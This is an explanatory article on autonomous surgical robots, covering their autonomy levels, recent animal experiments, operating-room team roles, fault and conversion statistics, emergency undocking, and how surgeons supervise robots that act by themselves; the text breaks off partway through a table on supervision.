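# Who should be present when a surgical robot operates: surgeons, engineers and hospital safety culture

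## What is an autonomous surgical robot, and who is in the operating room with it?

A surgical robot is a machine that moves surgical instruments, or the camera that shows them, under computer control. The best known is the da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical. A surgeon sits at a control station a few steps from the operating table, looks at a magnified picture from a camera inside the patient and moves a pair of hand controls. The robot's arms repeat those movements on a smaller scale, through cuts about a centimetre long. Surgeons performed about 3.15 million da Vinci procedures worldwide in 2025, according to *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026).

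An autonomous surgical robot carries out part of an operation by itself, such as milling a bone to a planned shape or placing a clip on a duct. A robot steered by a surgeon, by contrast, makes no decisions. Autonomous robots raise the question of who still needs to be in the operating room, and why. Nearly all experience with people around surgical robots comes from steered robots, and it does not necessarily apply to those that act alone.

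### The six autonomy levels

Most writers on the subject use a scale from 0 to 5 that Yang and colleagues proposed in *Science Robotics* in 2017. The table follows the summary of that scale in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, by the trauma surgeon Jacobs (2026). Most of the devices in it come from *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, a survey by Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024).

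| Autonomy level | What the robot does | What the human does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Nothing of its own | Performs every function | Hand-held keyhole instruments |
| 1, robot assistance | Follows the surgeon's movements | Steers continuously | da Vinci |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out one set task | Defines the task, starts it, watches | AquaBeam, a water jet that removes prostate tissue |
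| 3, conditional autonomy | Works out a plan for this patient and carries it out | Approves the plan, watches, can stop the robot | TSolution One, which mills bone for knee and hip implants |
| 4, high autonomy | Makes decisions during the operation | Supervises | No cleared product; the SRT-H experiment of 2025 comes nearest |
| 5, full autonomy | Performs the whole operation | Need not supervise | None |

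In practice, the dividing line is between levels 1 and 2. From level 2 upwards, a supervising surgeon watches the robot carry out a task by itself and can stop it or take over. With the AquaBeam, the surgeon views the prostate through a scope and by ultrasound and completes a map of the tissue to be removed, and the machine then directs the jet. With the TSolution One, planning software designs the bone cuts from the patient's own anatomy, and the robot makes them while the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool.

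The levels are not clear-cut, and papers classify the same kinds of system differently. Lee and colleagues put the bone-milling robot at level 3. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, put active bone milling at level 4, along with the lasers that reshape the cornea, and they rate the heart pacemaker at level 5 "in all but name". At the low end of the scale, the January 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* classes most commercial systems at level 0, while Lee and colleagues put them at level 1.

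Both sides agree on what the machines do, but they judge autonomy differently. Gumbs and colleagues look at who or what physically changes the tissue, which in bone milling is plainly the robot. Lee and colleagues give more weight to who makes the plan. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes a way around this disagreement, from a technical report by the International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for electrical equipment. The commission's scheme separates four questions: who generates the options, who selects one, who executes it and who monitors the result. For the TSolution One, the answers are software, surgeon, robot and surgeon, in that order. These answers are more useful than a single number for deciding who should be present, because they identify the jobs a person still has to do. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review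 from July 2026, similarly criticizes single labels for hiding who approves a risky action and who can override the machine.

### Cleared products and laboratory robots

Lee and colleagues still provide the best count of the surgical robots hospitals can buy. They reviewed 37,981 records from 2015 to December 2023 in the databases of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical devices for sale, and found 49 distinct surgical robots. Of these, 42 (86%) were at level 1, four (8%) at level 2 and three (6%) at level 3, the highest level found. The three at level 3 mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles for transplants.

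The count covers only one country, relied on a single researcher to screen the records, and is now three years old. No later count seems to have replaced it, since *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, from August 2026, and *The robotic PIANO*, from October 2026, both still rely on it. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, from January 2026, misreports the 6% at level 3 as robots that can suture or handle tissue by themselves, but none of those three robots does either.

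Jacobs, by contrast, states in the June 2026 *Bulletin* of the American College of Surgeons that robot-assisted surgery "has reached Level 4". The College labels the piece, a viewpoint, as the author's own opinion. It names no level 4 product, and the only autonomous operation it cites is a 2025 gallbladder experiment. The claim is defensible if Jacobs means that a laboratory robot has made its own decisions under human supervision, but it is wrong as a description of what happens to patients. The August 2026 review states that no level 4 or level 5 device is in clinical use.

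In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), at Johns Hopkins University and elsewhere, taught a da Vinci robot to do one part of a gallbladder removal, placing clips on the duct and artery that lead to the gallbladder and cutting between the clips. They worked on organs removed from pigs. The project page reports about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 gallbladders. In some of these, the person collecting the data deliberately steered the robot into a missed grasp or a bad alignment and then showed it how to recover.

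According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, the software has two layers. Every three seconds, the upper layer takes the five latest camera frames and issues an instruction in plain language, either the next step or a correction such as moving the left gripper closer. The lower layer turns that instruction into roughly the next two seconds of motion. In the test, the robot completed all 17 steps on each of eight gallbladders it had not encountered before, without human correction. It made mistakes along the way; in one case, the clip applier reached for both tubes at once, and the upper layer redirected it to one.

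The robot still paused for people to load new clips and swap the cutter for the clip applier, which is ordinary bedside work. It was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon in a preliminary comparison, though it moved more smoothly.

The 100% success rate, from eight gallbladders, does not establish the reliability that surgery requires. A robot that failed on three gallbladders in ten would still get through eight in a row about once in 17 tries. According to the project page, the chance of failure grows with the length of a procedure. If each of 17 steps succeeds 99 times in 100, and the steps are independent, about one run in six will include a failure. The team added red dye to imitate blood, and the robot coped, but the organs did not actually bleed or move with breathing. A later paper, *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), ran a version of the same system with a single camera view on three of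 the tasks, using nine other pig tissues and a simulator. In the simulator, the scissors sometimes missed the duct or cut the wrong tube. In a patient, cutting the wrong tube can sever the main bile duct, one of the worst injuries in gallbladder surgery.

SRT-H is easy to confuse with STAR, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, because the engineer Axel Krieger worked on both. STAR is older and does a different job, stitching two ends of bowel together. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports that it did this in four living pigs, with more evenly placed stitches than those of expert surgeons. But STAR relied on specially marked tissue and a plan fixed in advance, according to Fierce Biotech's *Johns Hopkins’ AI-powered, voice-controlled robot performs autonomous surgery*. SRT-H has shown more independence, because it works from ordinary camera pictures and chooses its next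 step, but it has not yet operated inside a living body.

Little of this has reached hospitals, partly because soft tissue is harder to plan for than bone. Bone keeps its shape, so a plan made before the operation still fits when the milling starts, but a gallbladder slides, stretches and bleeds. Software is another reason, since the robots that now act by themselves on patients mostly follow a programme. Lee and colleagues found only two robots whose FDA records mentioned machine learning, which helped with tasks such as steering the camera and measuring. The route to market also matters. Manufacturers took 44 of the 49 robots through a procedure that requires them to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. They would have trouble finding such a device for a robot that chooses its own next step.

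### Tests on living animals

Since SRT-H, learned systems have operated on living animals, with a surgeon close by. Yee and colleagues reported in September 2026 on a robot that removes a rabbit's appendix. They first attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 usable demonstrations on four rabbits. The trained robot then operated on four others. For each animal, the surgeon placed the instruments, checked the starting position and handed over control. The surgeon also pressed a key to signal each phase (approach, lift, approach for the cut, and cut). Control could return to the surgeon at any moment.

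The robot finished its task in three of the four rabbits, taking 15 to 34 seconds in each, and by itself activated the electrosurgical instrument, which cuts with electric current. In the fourth, an interlock stopped the arm at the hand-over, before it reached tissue, because an arm joint was near its limit. An interlock is a device or program that stops the robot or cuts its power when a set condition is met. The team completed the fourth operation by hand. All four animals were alive a week later.

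The key presses matter more than the three successes in deciding who should be present. Yee and colleagues had intended the robot to recognise the phases from the camera picture, but its estimate agreed with the surgeon's at only 24.6% of control steps. It could make the movements but could not reliably tell where in the operation it was. Yee and colleagues do not claim full autonomy, and with one attempt per animal on a single day, the results give little indication of how often such a robot would fail.

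In other work on living animals, the robot had a smaller role. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, from September 2026, a surgeon removed kidneys from pigs while a robot steered the camera by itself. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 studies of robot assistants. About 70% of them concerned camera work, and all 32 used simulators, models or organs outside the body. The August 2026 review found no human trials of surgical robots trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which software improves by trial and error.

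Two humanoid robots removed gallbladders from living pigs at the University of California San Diego in July 2026, but surgeons controlled them remotely, which is level 1 at most on the autonomy scale. The *New York Sun* headlined its story *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough* (Curl, 2026), although its subheading mentioned the remote control. Doctors were present in both operations. The surgeons worked from a console beside the operating table, according to The Next Web's *Humanoid robots just removed organs from live animals for the first time*, and in one operation a human surgeon also stood at the animal's side as assistant.

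*In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) was novel because of its machine, a commercially available humanoid that held ordinary manual instruments. Only months earlier, Cho, Mangulabnan and colleagues (2026) had written in *Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery* that no humanoid had yet assisted in an actual procedure. Their own humanoid, also steered by a person, held the camera during an operation on a cadaver.

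UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* reports that the pig operations took much longer than with existing surgical robots, partly because the team had to recalibrate the humanoids several times. In it, one of the surgeons says the humanoid is just as precise as a surgical robot, but bench measurements by Liang and colleagues do not support that. The instrument tip strayed 1.3 millimetres from a straight line, close to the roughly one millimetre of clinical robots, but it was off by about 10 millimetres on circles 80 millimetres across.

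### The people around the table

Suppose a hospital removes a gallbladder with a da Vinci robot. The anaesthetist puts the patient to sleep and monitors breathing and circulation until the operation ends. A scrub nurse, in sterile gown and gloves, prepares and passes the instruments, while a circulating nurse, who is not sterile, fetches supplies and deals with equipment around the room. The surgeon makes small cuts and puts a tube through each. The team then wheels up the robot and fastens its arms to the tubes, which surgeons call docking. The surgeon leaves the table and sits at the control station to steer the robot's instruments, and is now called the console surgeon.

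The bedside assistant, often a junior surgeon or a specially trained nurse, stays within reach of the patient, changes instruments and provides suction. The split between console and bedside is the main difference from older surgery, in which the person in charge stood over the patient. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) notes that the split affects the surgeon's relationship with the rest of the team, especially with a closed console like the da Vinci's, where the surgeon's face is in a viewer. The console surgeon has the best view of the gallbladder but a poor view of the room, so the assistant may be the first to see a robot arm pressing on the patient's leg.

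Three more people may be involved, and none of them appears in every operation:

- The clinical engineer is a hospital employee who maintains medical equipment and helps when it fails. Engineers usually work elsewhere in the building and come when the team calls.
- The device representative works for the manufacturer and attends operations to advise on its product. The same person often also sells it.
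- The proctor is an experienced surgeon who attends to guide a colleague new to a procedure or a robot. A proctor can advise from behind the console or sit at a second one. Spirito, Sciorio and colleagues (2026), in *Adjacent-room dual-console Remote Surgical Training (ReST) with takeover capability*, tried out a set-up on pigs with the second console in the next room.

Undocking means detaching the robot's arms from the patient so that people can reach the body. It happens at the end of every robotic operation, and in an emergency it has to happen fast. Conversion means abandoning the robotic method partway and finishing by ordinary keyhole or open surgery, and it can happen even when the robot hasn't broken down. *Implementation of a Robotic Surgical Program With the Dexter Robotic Surgery System* describes 59 gallbladder removals with a newer robot, two of which were converted to ordinary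 keyhole surgery. In one, the robot's arms collided because of the patient's build and could not reach the inflamed gallbladder. In the other, the team found a liver tumour, and the young surgeon operating was advised to finish without the robot. Both operations required someone in the room who could do the surgery by hand.

In telesurgery, the console surgeon works at another site, and a network connects the controls to the robot. Jacobs mentions a surgeon in London who in 2026 removed the prostate of a patient in Gibraltar, more than 1,000 miles away. A human still makes every movement, so distance does not make the robot autonomous, although headlines about surgery "without a surgeon" tend to blur the distinction. The bedside assistant matters more in telesurgery because the console surgeon cannot walk over to the table.

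When the robot acts by itself, the console surgeon becomes a supervising surgeon, and a takeover becomes possible, meaning that a human stops the robot's own action and continues by hand or by remote control. This can't happen with a steered robot, because the surgeon already controls the instruments. The other jobs change less than one might expect. Somebody still reloaded the clips for SRT-H, and somebody has to look after the anaesthetic. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* predicts that new people will join the team, including engineers who fit robots into the work of the operating room, but notes that it is unclear which new roles will develop beyond company representatives.

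Each person in the operating room sees something different, so the patient's safety depends partly on what they tell each other. Safety culture means the shared habits and beliefs that determine whether staff notice, report and act on danger. In a robotic operation, it affects whether a nurse who sees an arm pressing on the patient speaks up at once, and whether the surgeon at the console stops to listen. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* reports higher rates of complications and deaths in teams with poor, unstructured communication, and warns that a surgeon who acts as the sole decision-maker can cause a catastrophe by ignoring others' concerns. That evidence comes from surgical teams in general, and nobody has yet had the chance to study a team whose robot makes its own decisions while operating on a human patient.

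## What goes wrong with surgical robots, and how is a fault handled?

Most faults in surgical robots are minor. For example, an instrument breaks, the bedside assistant replaces it, and the operation resumes after a few minutes. Some faults stop the whole robot, and the team must get it working again or finish without it. Occasionally the robot keeps working but does the wrong thing, which is harder to notice. Nearly all the evidence on faults comes from robots that a surgeon steers and from joint-replacement robots, only a few of which cut bone by themselves.

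The largest study of such faults is now mostly of historical interest. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues used software to read reports about surgical robots submitted to MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device problems, from 2000 to 2013. They found 10,624 reports, over a period in which US surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions, and the other 1,028 had a different label or none. The fault interrupted the operation in 1,104 cases (10.4% of the reports). Teams restarted the robot in 334 cases, switched to non-robotic surgery in 780 and postponed the operation in 270, and some did more than one of these.

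The robot did not necessarily cause the deaths recorded in this database. Alemzadeh and colleagues reviewed 86 reports of deaths from before 2013. The people who filed them attributed half to the ordinary risks of surgery, 12% to the patient's earlier health and 7% to mistakes by staff, and gave no cause for the rest. An earlier preprint with the same title (Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues, 2015) attributed about a third to ordinary risks, so classifying the deaths evidently involves judgement. Injuries were more closely linked to the machine, with 254 of the 410 that the researchers reviewed (62%) involving a malfunction. The figures also describe older robots, since Intuitive Surgical launched the da Vinci Xi, now its most widely studied model, only in 2014.

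### What each kind of fault demands

In 1,557 of the US reports, pieces of broken or burnt instruments fell into the patient. The team then has to notice that a piece is missing, find it and take it out. This takes time, but only 38 of these cases led to a switch to surgery without the robot. An injury was involved in 119 of the cases and a death in one.

Either the console surgeon or the person at the table may be the first to notice a damaged instrument. Ogihara, Omata and colleagues (2024), in *Intraoperative robotic surgical system-related problems in robot-assisted thoracoscopic surgery*, describe two cases at a Tokyo hospital. In one chest operation, the console surgeon noticed that the instrument no longer bent fully and realised that a wire had snapped. In another, the doctor at the bedside saw that a plastic tip had broken. Sometimes nobody notices during the operation, and a later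 scan reveals the fragment. For this reason, Büdeyri, Ramspott and colleagues (2026), in *When seconds matter*, recommend looking at the instrument's jaws at every instrument change and again at the end of the operation.

Electrical arcing appeared in fewer reports (1,111) but injured patients more often, with about one report in six mentioning an injury such as a burn. Many robotic instruments cut or seal tissue with electric current, and if the insulation near the tip splits, the current can jump to tissue the surgeon did not mean to touch. Someone has to switch off the current, replace the instrument and search for damage, which may be some distance from where the surgeon was working.

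Unintended operation of instruments accounted for 1,078 reports, with 52 injuries and two deaths. (The abstract gives its share as 8.6%, but the count matches the 10.1% in the results.) The category includes arms moving by themselves, but also instruments that would not open or close, or that the robot failed to recognise. Uncommanded movement does seem to occur. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2026) lists a US claim, settled for $700,000, that an arm moved spontaneously during a gallbladder removal and tore the patient's liver. If this happens, the surgeon or the bedside assistant must stop the robot at once and then decide whether it is safe to keep using.

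Software errors, frozen arms and lost images were less common but far more likely to end the robotic operation. System errors and image problems together made up 7.4% of the reports but contributed to 59% of the conversions and 82% of the restarts. A frozen arm is often the result of a safety interlock working as intended. The robot checks itself continuously and stops when it detects a problem it cannot correct. In one of the Tokyo operations, the robot detected an abnormal current when the bedside doctor used an electric scalpel, and it shut down immediately.

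Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, found the same pattern in 521 US reports on robotic hip replacement from 2017 to 2021, which described 546 events. Hardware failures made up 304 of the events but caused only four of the 75 conversions. The most common was a broken handle or platform used to hammer the new hip socket into place, and a surgeon can replace a broken handle. Software failures made up 52 events but caused 32 conversions. Typically, the robot could not match its plan to the patient's bones or its tracking camera lost connection, and the robot is of no use without a working map of the bones.

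| Fault | Share of US reports with conversion, 2000–2013 | Who usually acts first | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken instrument or lost fragment | 2% | Bedside assistant, scrub nurse | Inspecting instruments; finding and removing small pieces |
| Electrical arcing | 2% | Console surgeon | Recognising burns; replacing the instrument |
| Unintended movement, or an instrument that does not respond | 9% | Console surgeon, bedside assistant | Stopping the robot; releasing its jaws by hand |
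| Lost or blurred image | 53% | Circulating nurse, clinical engineer | Tracing cables and video connections |
| System error or frozen arms | 62% | Console surgeon, circulating nurse | Reading error lights; restarting the robot safely |
| Fault that remains after a restart | No separate count | Whole team | Undocking; finishing the operation by hand |
| Wrong action without an alarm | No separate count | Surgeon | Knowing the anatomy; checking the result independently |

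The percentages come from Alemzadeh and colleagues, and roles differ between hospitals. Most of these faults need surgical or nursing skill to handle. The main exceptions are lost images and system errors. Because they end so many robotic operations, they are the best reason to have an engineer available nearby.

### How often robots fail

Nobody can calculate a true failure rate from these reports, because a reporting database doesn't reliably record the number of faults or the number of operations. US rules require manufacturers and hospitals to report certain events, while doctors, nurses and patients may report voluntarily. Manufacturers and distributors filed 98% of the reports that Alemzadeh and colleagues collected. A fault that staff fix without telling the company will probably not appear, so the count depends partly on staff reporting habits.

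Deciding what counts as a malfunction is also partly a matter of judgement. According to *Reported Events Associated With Spine Robots*, a malfunction that harmed no one still belongs in the database if it could cause death or injury if it happened again. In 2012 Intuitive Surgical changed how it reported malfunctions, mostly broken instrument cables, and in early 2013 the FDA and the press raised concerns about robotic surgery. Reports averaged about 550 per 100,000 operations from 2004 to 2011 and reached about 1,000 in 2013, but injuries and deaths stayed near 83 per 100,000 throughout. The rise most likely came from companies reporting more, rather than from robots becoming twice as unreliable.

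Alemzadeh and colleagues gathered studies in which hospitals counted their own robot faults. On average, the robot malfunctioned in 3% of operations, about six times the 0.46% implied by the database. Results for individual studies ranged from 0.4% to 8.0%. A failure led to conversion in an average of 0.9% of operations.

Graefe and colleagues found a delay in 28.0% of their reports, averaging 17.9 minutes and lasting up to an hour. The share of all robotic hip replacements that run late can't be calculated from this figure, because an operation that went well would not generate a report. They also give the share of conversions as 13.0%, which is 71 of the 546 events, but it would be 13.6% of the 521 reports.

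The same limits apply to *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia* (Rowe and Rowe, 2026), which covers 140 reports on joint-replacement robots and navigation systems from July 2012 to December 2025. Companies filed 137 of them. The yearly number rose from 16 in 2024 to 48 in 2025. Australian surgeons performed 28,008 robotic bone and joint procedures in the financial year 2023–24, but comparable figures exist for only one other year, so Rowe and Rowe did not calculate a rate. The number of reports may well rise further even if the robots get no worse, because Australian hospitals have had to report device problems since March 2026.

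Studies that follow every patient at a hospital are more useful, although small. Ogihara and colleagues reviewed 544 consecutive chest operations with da Vinci robots between 2012 and 2022. They counted 15 problems (2.8%), four with the robot and 11 with its instruments. Five of the 11 were failures of the robotic stapler, which seals and cuts airways and blood vessels. In each case, the bedside doctor finished the cut with an ordinary stapler. No patient needed an emergency conversion and none died within 90 days. With only 544 operations, the true rate of emergency conversion could still be as high as about one in 180.

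In *Exploring robotic total hysterectomies*, Abendstein, Prugger and colleagues (2024) studied 295 removals of the womb with the Senhance robot at hospitals in Lithuania and Austria. They recorded malfunctions, defined as faults that made the robot stop the surgery, in 10 operations (3.4%). The abstract gives 12 (4.1%), apparently because it counts faults and two operations had two each. Three operations ended in conversion, two because of difficult anatomy and one because of a complication. The robot also reached the limits of its movement in 74 of 236 operations in Lithuania but one of 59 in Austria. Both teams used the same type of robot, so the gap may partly reflect what each thought worth recording.

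The figures are similar for Hugo, a newer Medtronic robot with each arm on its own cart. Arroyo, Sánchez-Romero and colleagues (2024) reported two arm faults and no conversions in 40 bowel operations in *Utility guideline and considerations for the novel Hugo™ RAS (robotic-assisted surgery) system*. *The Hugo™ RAS system in gynecologic robotic surgery*, a review of about 440 operations, reports six conversions, two of them because the console had failed.

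A reasonable estimate for steered robots is therefore that faults occur in about 3% of operations and lead to conversion in less than 1%. A hospital that performs 400 robotic operations a year would have about a dozen faults and perhaps three or four conversions because of them, or fewer with current machines. A nurse or assistant might go years without taking part in such a conversion.

### When a restart does not work

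Suppose the arms of a da Vinci Xi freeze while a surgeon is removing a prostate. The steps below draw on reported cases and on *Standardising robotic system setup* (2025), in which Shakir, Lingam and colleagues asked experienced robotic surgeons and assistants from 13 countries what a bedside assistant must know.

1. The console surgeon notices that the instruments no longer follow the hand controls, and tells the room. The bedside assistant reads the lights on the robot. Orange means that someone can clear the fault with a button, and red means that someone must switch the robot off and on again. The circulating nurse checks the cables, since an unplugged power cable had stopped the robot in one of the Tokyo operations.
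2. The team makes the patient safe. The console surgeon says what each instrument is holding, and the bedside assistant checks that nothing is bleeding or under tension. The anaesthetist judges whether the patient can tolerate a wait.
3. The circulating nurse or a clinical engineer restarts the robot, and the instruments can stay in the patient meanwhile. A restart cleared all four system faults in Tokyo. In two of these, the instruments had been moving unevenly, and nobody found out why.
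4. If the fault remains, the console surgeon decides whether to convert. The scrub nurse prepares the instruments for keyhole or open surgery without waiting for the decision.
5. The bedside assistant takes out the robot's instruments and detaches its arms. If a pair of jaws is stuck on tissue, the assistant opens it with a small hexagonal key from the sterile set. The circulating nurse then drives the robot away. It will not drive while any arm is still attached to a port, the tube through which the instruments enter the body. Without power, someone has to turn a lever at its base, and two people have to push all 840 kilograms of it.
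6. The console surgeon puts on a sterile gown and gloves, goes to the table and finishes the operation by hand.

Researchers use "non-recoverable" for different kinds of fault. Shakir and colleagues apply it to red-light faults, even though a restart may clear them, whereas Alemzadeh and colleagues apply it to faults that end the robotic operation. A team that knows only one of these meanings might convert too soon, or keep restarting a robot that will not recover.

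The decision to convert is hard to reduce to a rule. Alemzadeh and colleagues describe a heart or chest operation in which an electronic part failed and the robot could not recover. Instead of converting, the surgeon carried on, moving the camera by hand. The operation became very long, the gas that holds the body cavity open escaped, and the patient was injured. In *Perceived learning curve of the nursing team using the da vinci XI*, a study of nurses at a Brazilian hospital, one nurse recalls a surgeon who converted to open surgery after a power failure, even though the robot had restarted, because it might fail again. When one of Hugo's four arms did not start, Arroyo and colleagues operated with the other three, and a Medtronic engineer repaired the arm within 48 hours.

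The Brazilian surgeon's caution was reasonable because a robot that has recovered for no known reason may stop again at a worse moment, and conversion is not in itself a complication.

### Emergency undocking

The team usually has time to think when a robot freezes, but not when an artery tears or the patient goes into cardiac arrest. *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery* (Ryan, Shakir and Francis, October 2026) gives 37 statements on what to do, each approved by at least 80% of an international panel. The panel had 52 members at the start and about 40 in the later rounds.

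The console surgeon declares the emergency aloud and says which robot arms must be detached. The rest of the team repeats the order and stops all other tasks. The next step depends on whether the team still has control of the situation.

If a robot arm is pressing on the bleeding vessel, the arm stays in place until someone has stopped the bleeding another way. An early version of this rule required the team to insert an extra port for an ordinary keyhole instrument first. Only two thirds of the panel accepted it. Some members pointed out that ordinary instruments fit through the robot's own ports, and others said that surgeons often leave the arm in place until they have opened the abdomen. The final version allows either method, and all 40 members who voted on it agreed.

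If nobody can control the bleeding, or the heart or breathing is failing, the console surgeon orders the instruments out immediately. The anaesthetist leads the resuscitation. The panel also agreed unanimously that a bedside assistant with the right training may open the abdomen and pack it to slow the bleeding before the console surgeon reaches the table. In the worst emergencies, the patient may therefore depend on the assistant's surgical skill for the first minute or two.

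Ryan and colleagues stress that these statements are opinion. About a third of the panel had never been present at an emergency undocking. The panel included no scrub or circulating nurses, although the statements require circulating staff to move the robot. It never voted on the order of the steps, which matters as much in an emergency as the steps themselves. Twelve of the 37 statements also depend on the robot's design. For example, a da Vinci Xi carries all its arms on one cart, while a team using Hugo can wheel away one arm without moving another.

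Experts disagree about who may give the order to undock. Ryan and colleagues' panel agreed unanimously that the surgeon should declare it, but the panel included only two anaesthetists. A hospital protocol that Büdeyri and colleagues describe also lets the anaesthetist call "Emergency undock" for problems with the airway or the heart. This seems the better rule, because the anaesthetist is watching the heart monitor and the console surgeon is not.

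There is also disagreement about preparation. In the survey by Shakir and colleagues, 95% of respondents wanted bedside assistants to attend undocking simulations, but only 47% thought it essential to assign emergency roles at the briefing before each operation. Shakir and colleagues suggest that the emergency may be too rare to discuss every time. A standing rule on who does what would make this repeated discussion unnecessary, as long as new staff learn it.

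Practice makes teams faster. *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery* (Hübler, Hensel and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated cardiac arrest in real operating rooms, with a mannequin attached to a robot. Six teams went through it three times, the third time without warning after several months. The average time from the arrest to the first chest compression fell from 58 to 32 seconds. Undocking the robot took about half a minute in every round, but the teams learned to start it sooner and move on to compressions faster. In the first round, only two teams turned on the lights, which are usually low during robotic surgery, and only two called for help from outside the room. By the third round, all six turned on the lights and five called for help.

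Undocking took 21 seconds with the da Vinci and 41 seconds with Hugo, but chest compressions started about equally soon because some Hugo teams began them while the robot's arms were still attached. Hübler and colleagues advise against making this a rule, because someone could start compressions with an instrument still inside the patient.

These times are probably close to the best a team can achieve, because the robots had power, the mannequin did not bleed, and everyone had at least a year's experience with the machine. In an earlier study at the same hospital, routine undocking from real patients took four minutes with the da Vinci and almost six with Hugo, but nobody was in a hurry.

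### What changes when the robot acts by itself

The best evidence on faults in autonomous robots comes from ROBODOC, the bone-milling forerunner of the TSolution One. The surgeon has to press an emergency stop if something unexpected happens, according to *Orthopedic surgical robotic systems in knee arthroplasty*. Early results varied widely. *Complications and downsides of the robotic total knee arthroplasty* cites a 2011 study in which surgeons abandoned the robot in 22 of 62 knee replacements, ten of them after milling had begun. A German surgeon switched to manual surgery for technical reasons in only five of the first 100 ROBODOC knee replacements, according to *A Perspective on Robotic Assistance for Knee Arthroplasty*.

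A surgeon can usually take over from a robot partway through milling bone, because a partly milled knee keeps its shape while the team fetches the manual instruments. Taking over is harder in soft tissue. If a robot stopped between placing the clips on an artery and cutting it, the supervising surgeon would need to know exactly which clips had closed properly before continuing. A surgeon operating the robot from a console would know this from having placed the clips, but a supervisor would need to have watched closely.

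Interlocks can also stop a robot too readily. *Portable endovascular disposable robotic assistant (PEDRA) for image-guided peripheral endovascular interventions*, from November 2026, reports on a robot that guides instruments into blood vessels. In five of the first ten patients, an oversensitive safety function put the robot into error mode and the doctors continued by hand. After the developers updated the device, this did not happen in the next ten. None of the 20 patients had a complication. Needless stops do little harm as long as someone present can finish the procedure.

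A robot that smoothly does the wrong thing is harder to notice than one that stops. *Evidence for robots* cites a series of ROBODOC hip replacements in which 9.3% had technical complications. Some were harmless stops, but in others the robot milled a defect into the bony prominence at the top of the thigh bone or damaged the hip socket.

The Australian reports contain many silent errors, although they mostly concern systems that guide the surgeon's tool or limit where it can cut. In eight of 15 reports on an older navigation system, the screen showed a good result that didn't match the actual one, and no error message appeared. One surgeon using the ROSA robot planned to remove 9.5 millimetres of bone and the system confirmed the cut, but the piece measured 13 millimetres. Nine reports on the MAKO robot described cuts beyond the planned limits, typically 1.5 to 3 millimetres too deep, even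 though the function meant to prevent this was switched on.

Warning software can also fail without alerting anyone. In 11 reports from early 2025, software on the NAVIO and Cori robots did not properly warn the surgeon that a planned cut would notch the front of the thigh bone and weaken it. In one case the surgeon made the cut and had to smooth the bone by hand. Rowe and Rowe found the reports under four different headings in the database, so a regulator who looked only at the headings could have missed that they described the same defect.

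Surgeons discover some errors only after the operation, including 20 badly angled hip sockets in the reports that Graefe and colleagues collected. A robot can also do harm without any recorded malfunction, so an error light would not reveal every problem. *Comparison of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures Between Robotic-Assisted and Manual Total Hip Arthroplasty* cites a trial of ROBODOC in which 18% of the robotic hips later dislocated, compared with 4% of those done by hand. Surgeons had to operate again on 15% of the robotic group and 3% of the manual group. The trial tested an early machine, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

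Robots that learn from examples will probably make more errors of this kind. When SRT-H reached for two tubes at once, and when a later version cut the wrong tube in a simulator, nothing had broken. The usual self-checks look for faults such as a damaged part, an abnormal current or a lost signal, but don't check whether the scissors are around the right tube. The main safeguard is therefore the supervising surgeon's knowledge of anatomy, which helps only if the surgeon can react in time.

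Independent checks at fixed points would rely less on quick reactions. In the ROSA case, the surgeon found the error by measuring the piece of bone. A surgeon can often correct a bad bone cut or choose a different implant, but a severed bile duct is much harder to repair. With soft tissue, the robot would therefore have to pause before each cut until the surgeon had confirmed what it was about to sever.

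## What can a surgeon do while supervising a robot that operates by itself?

A supervising surgeon can stop the robot, take over from it, or approve or reject its next action. These options protect the patient only if the surgeon can see a mistake coming and still has time to act. In a September 2026 experiment in which a robot cut tumours out of model kidneys, the supervisor had about three seconds to stop a cut that went the wrong way. Drivers who take back control of a self-driving car need almost that long to make their first move, which suggests that a supervisor can do more good before a cut than during it.

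In interviews for *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, participants expected the surgeon to stay involved throughout, adapt to changes and step in if necessary, even when the robot did the operating. They also said the surgeon might rely on the robot too much.

### The four steps of supervision

When a robot is about to cut the duct that leads to the gallbladder, the supervising surgeon has to notice what is happening, judge whether the cut is right, decide what to do, and intervene if necessary.

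| Step | Information the surgeon needs | Controls the surgeon needs |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive | A clear view of the duct and scissors; a display of where the robot will move next | A way to move the camera or get a second view |
| Judge | Knowledge of the anatomy and of the mistakes this robot tends to make | A way to pause the robot while comparing its plan with the tissue |
| Decide | How certain the software is; what happens to the patient if the robot stops now | Authority to stop the robot without asking anyone |
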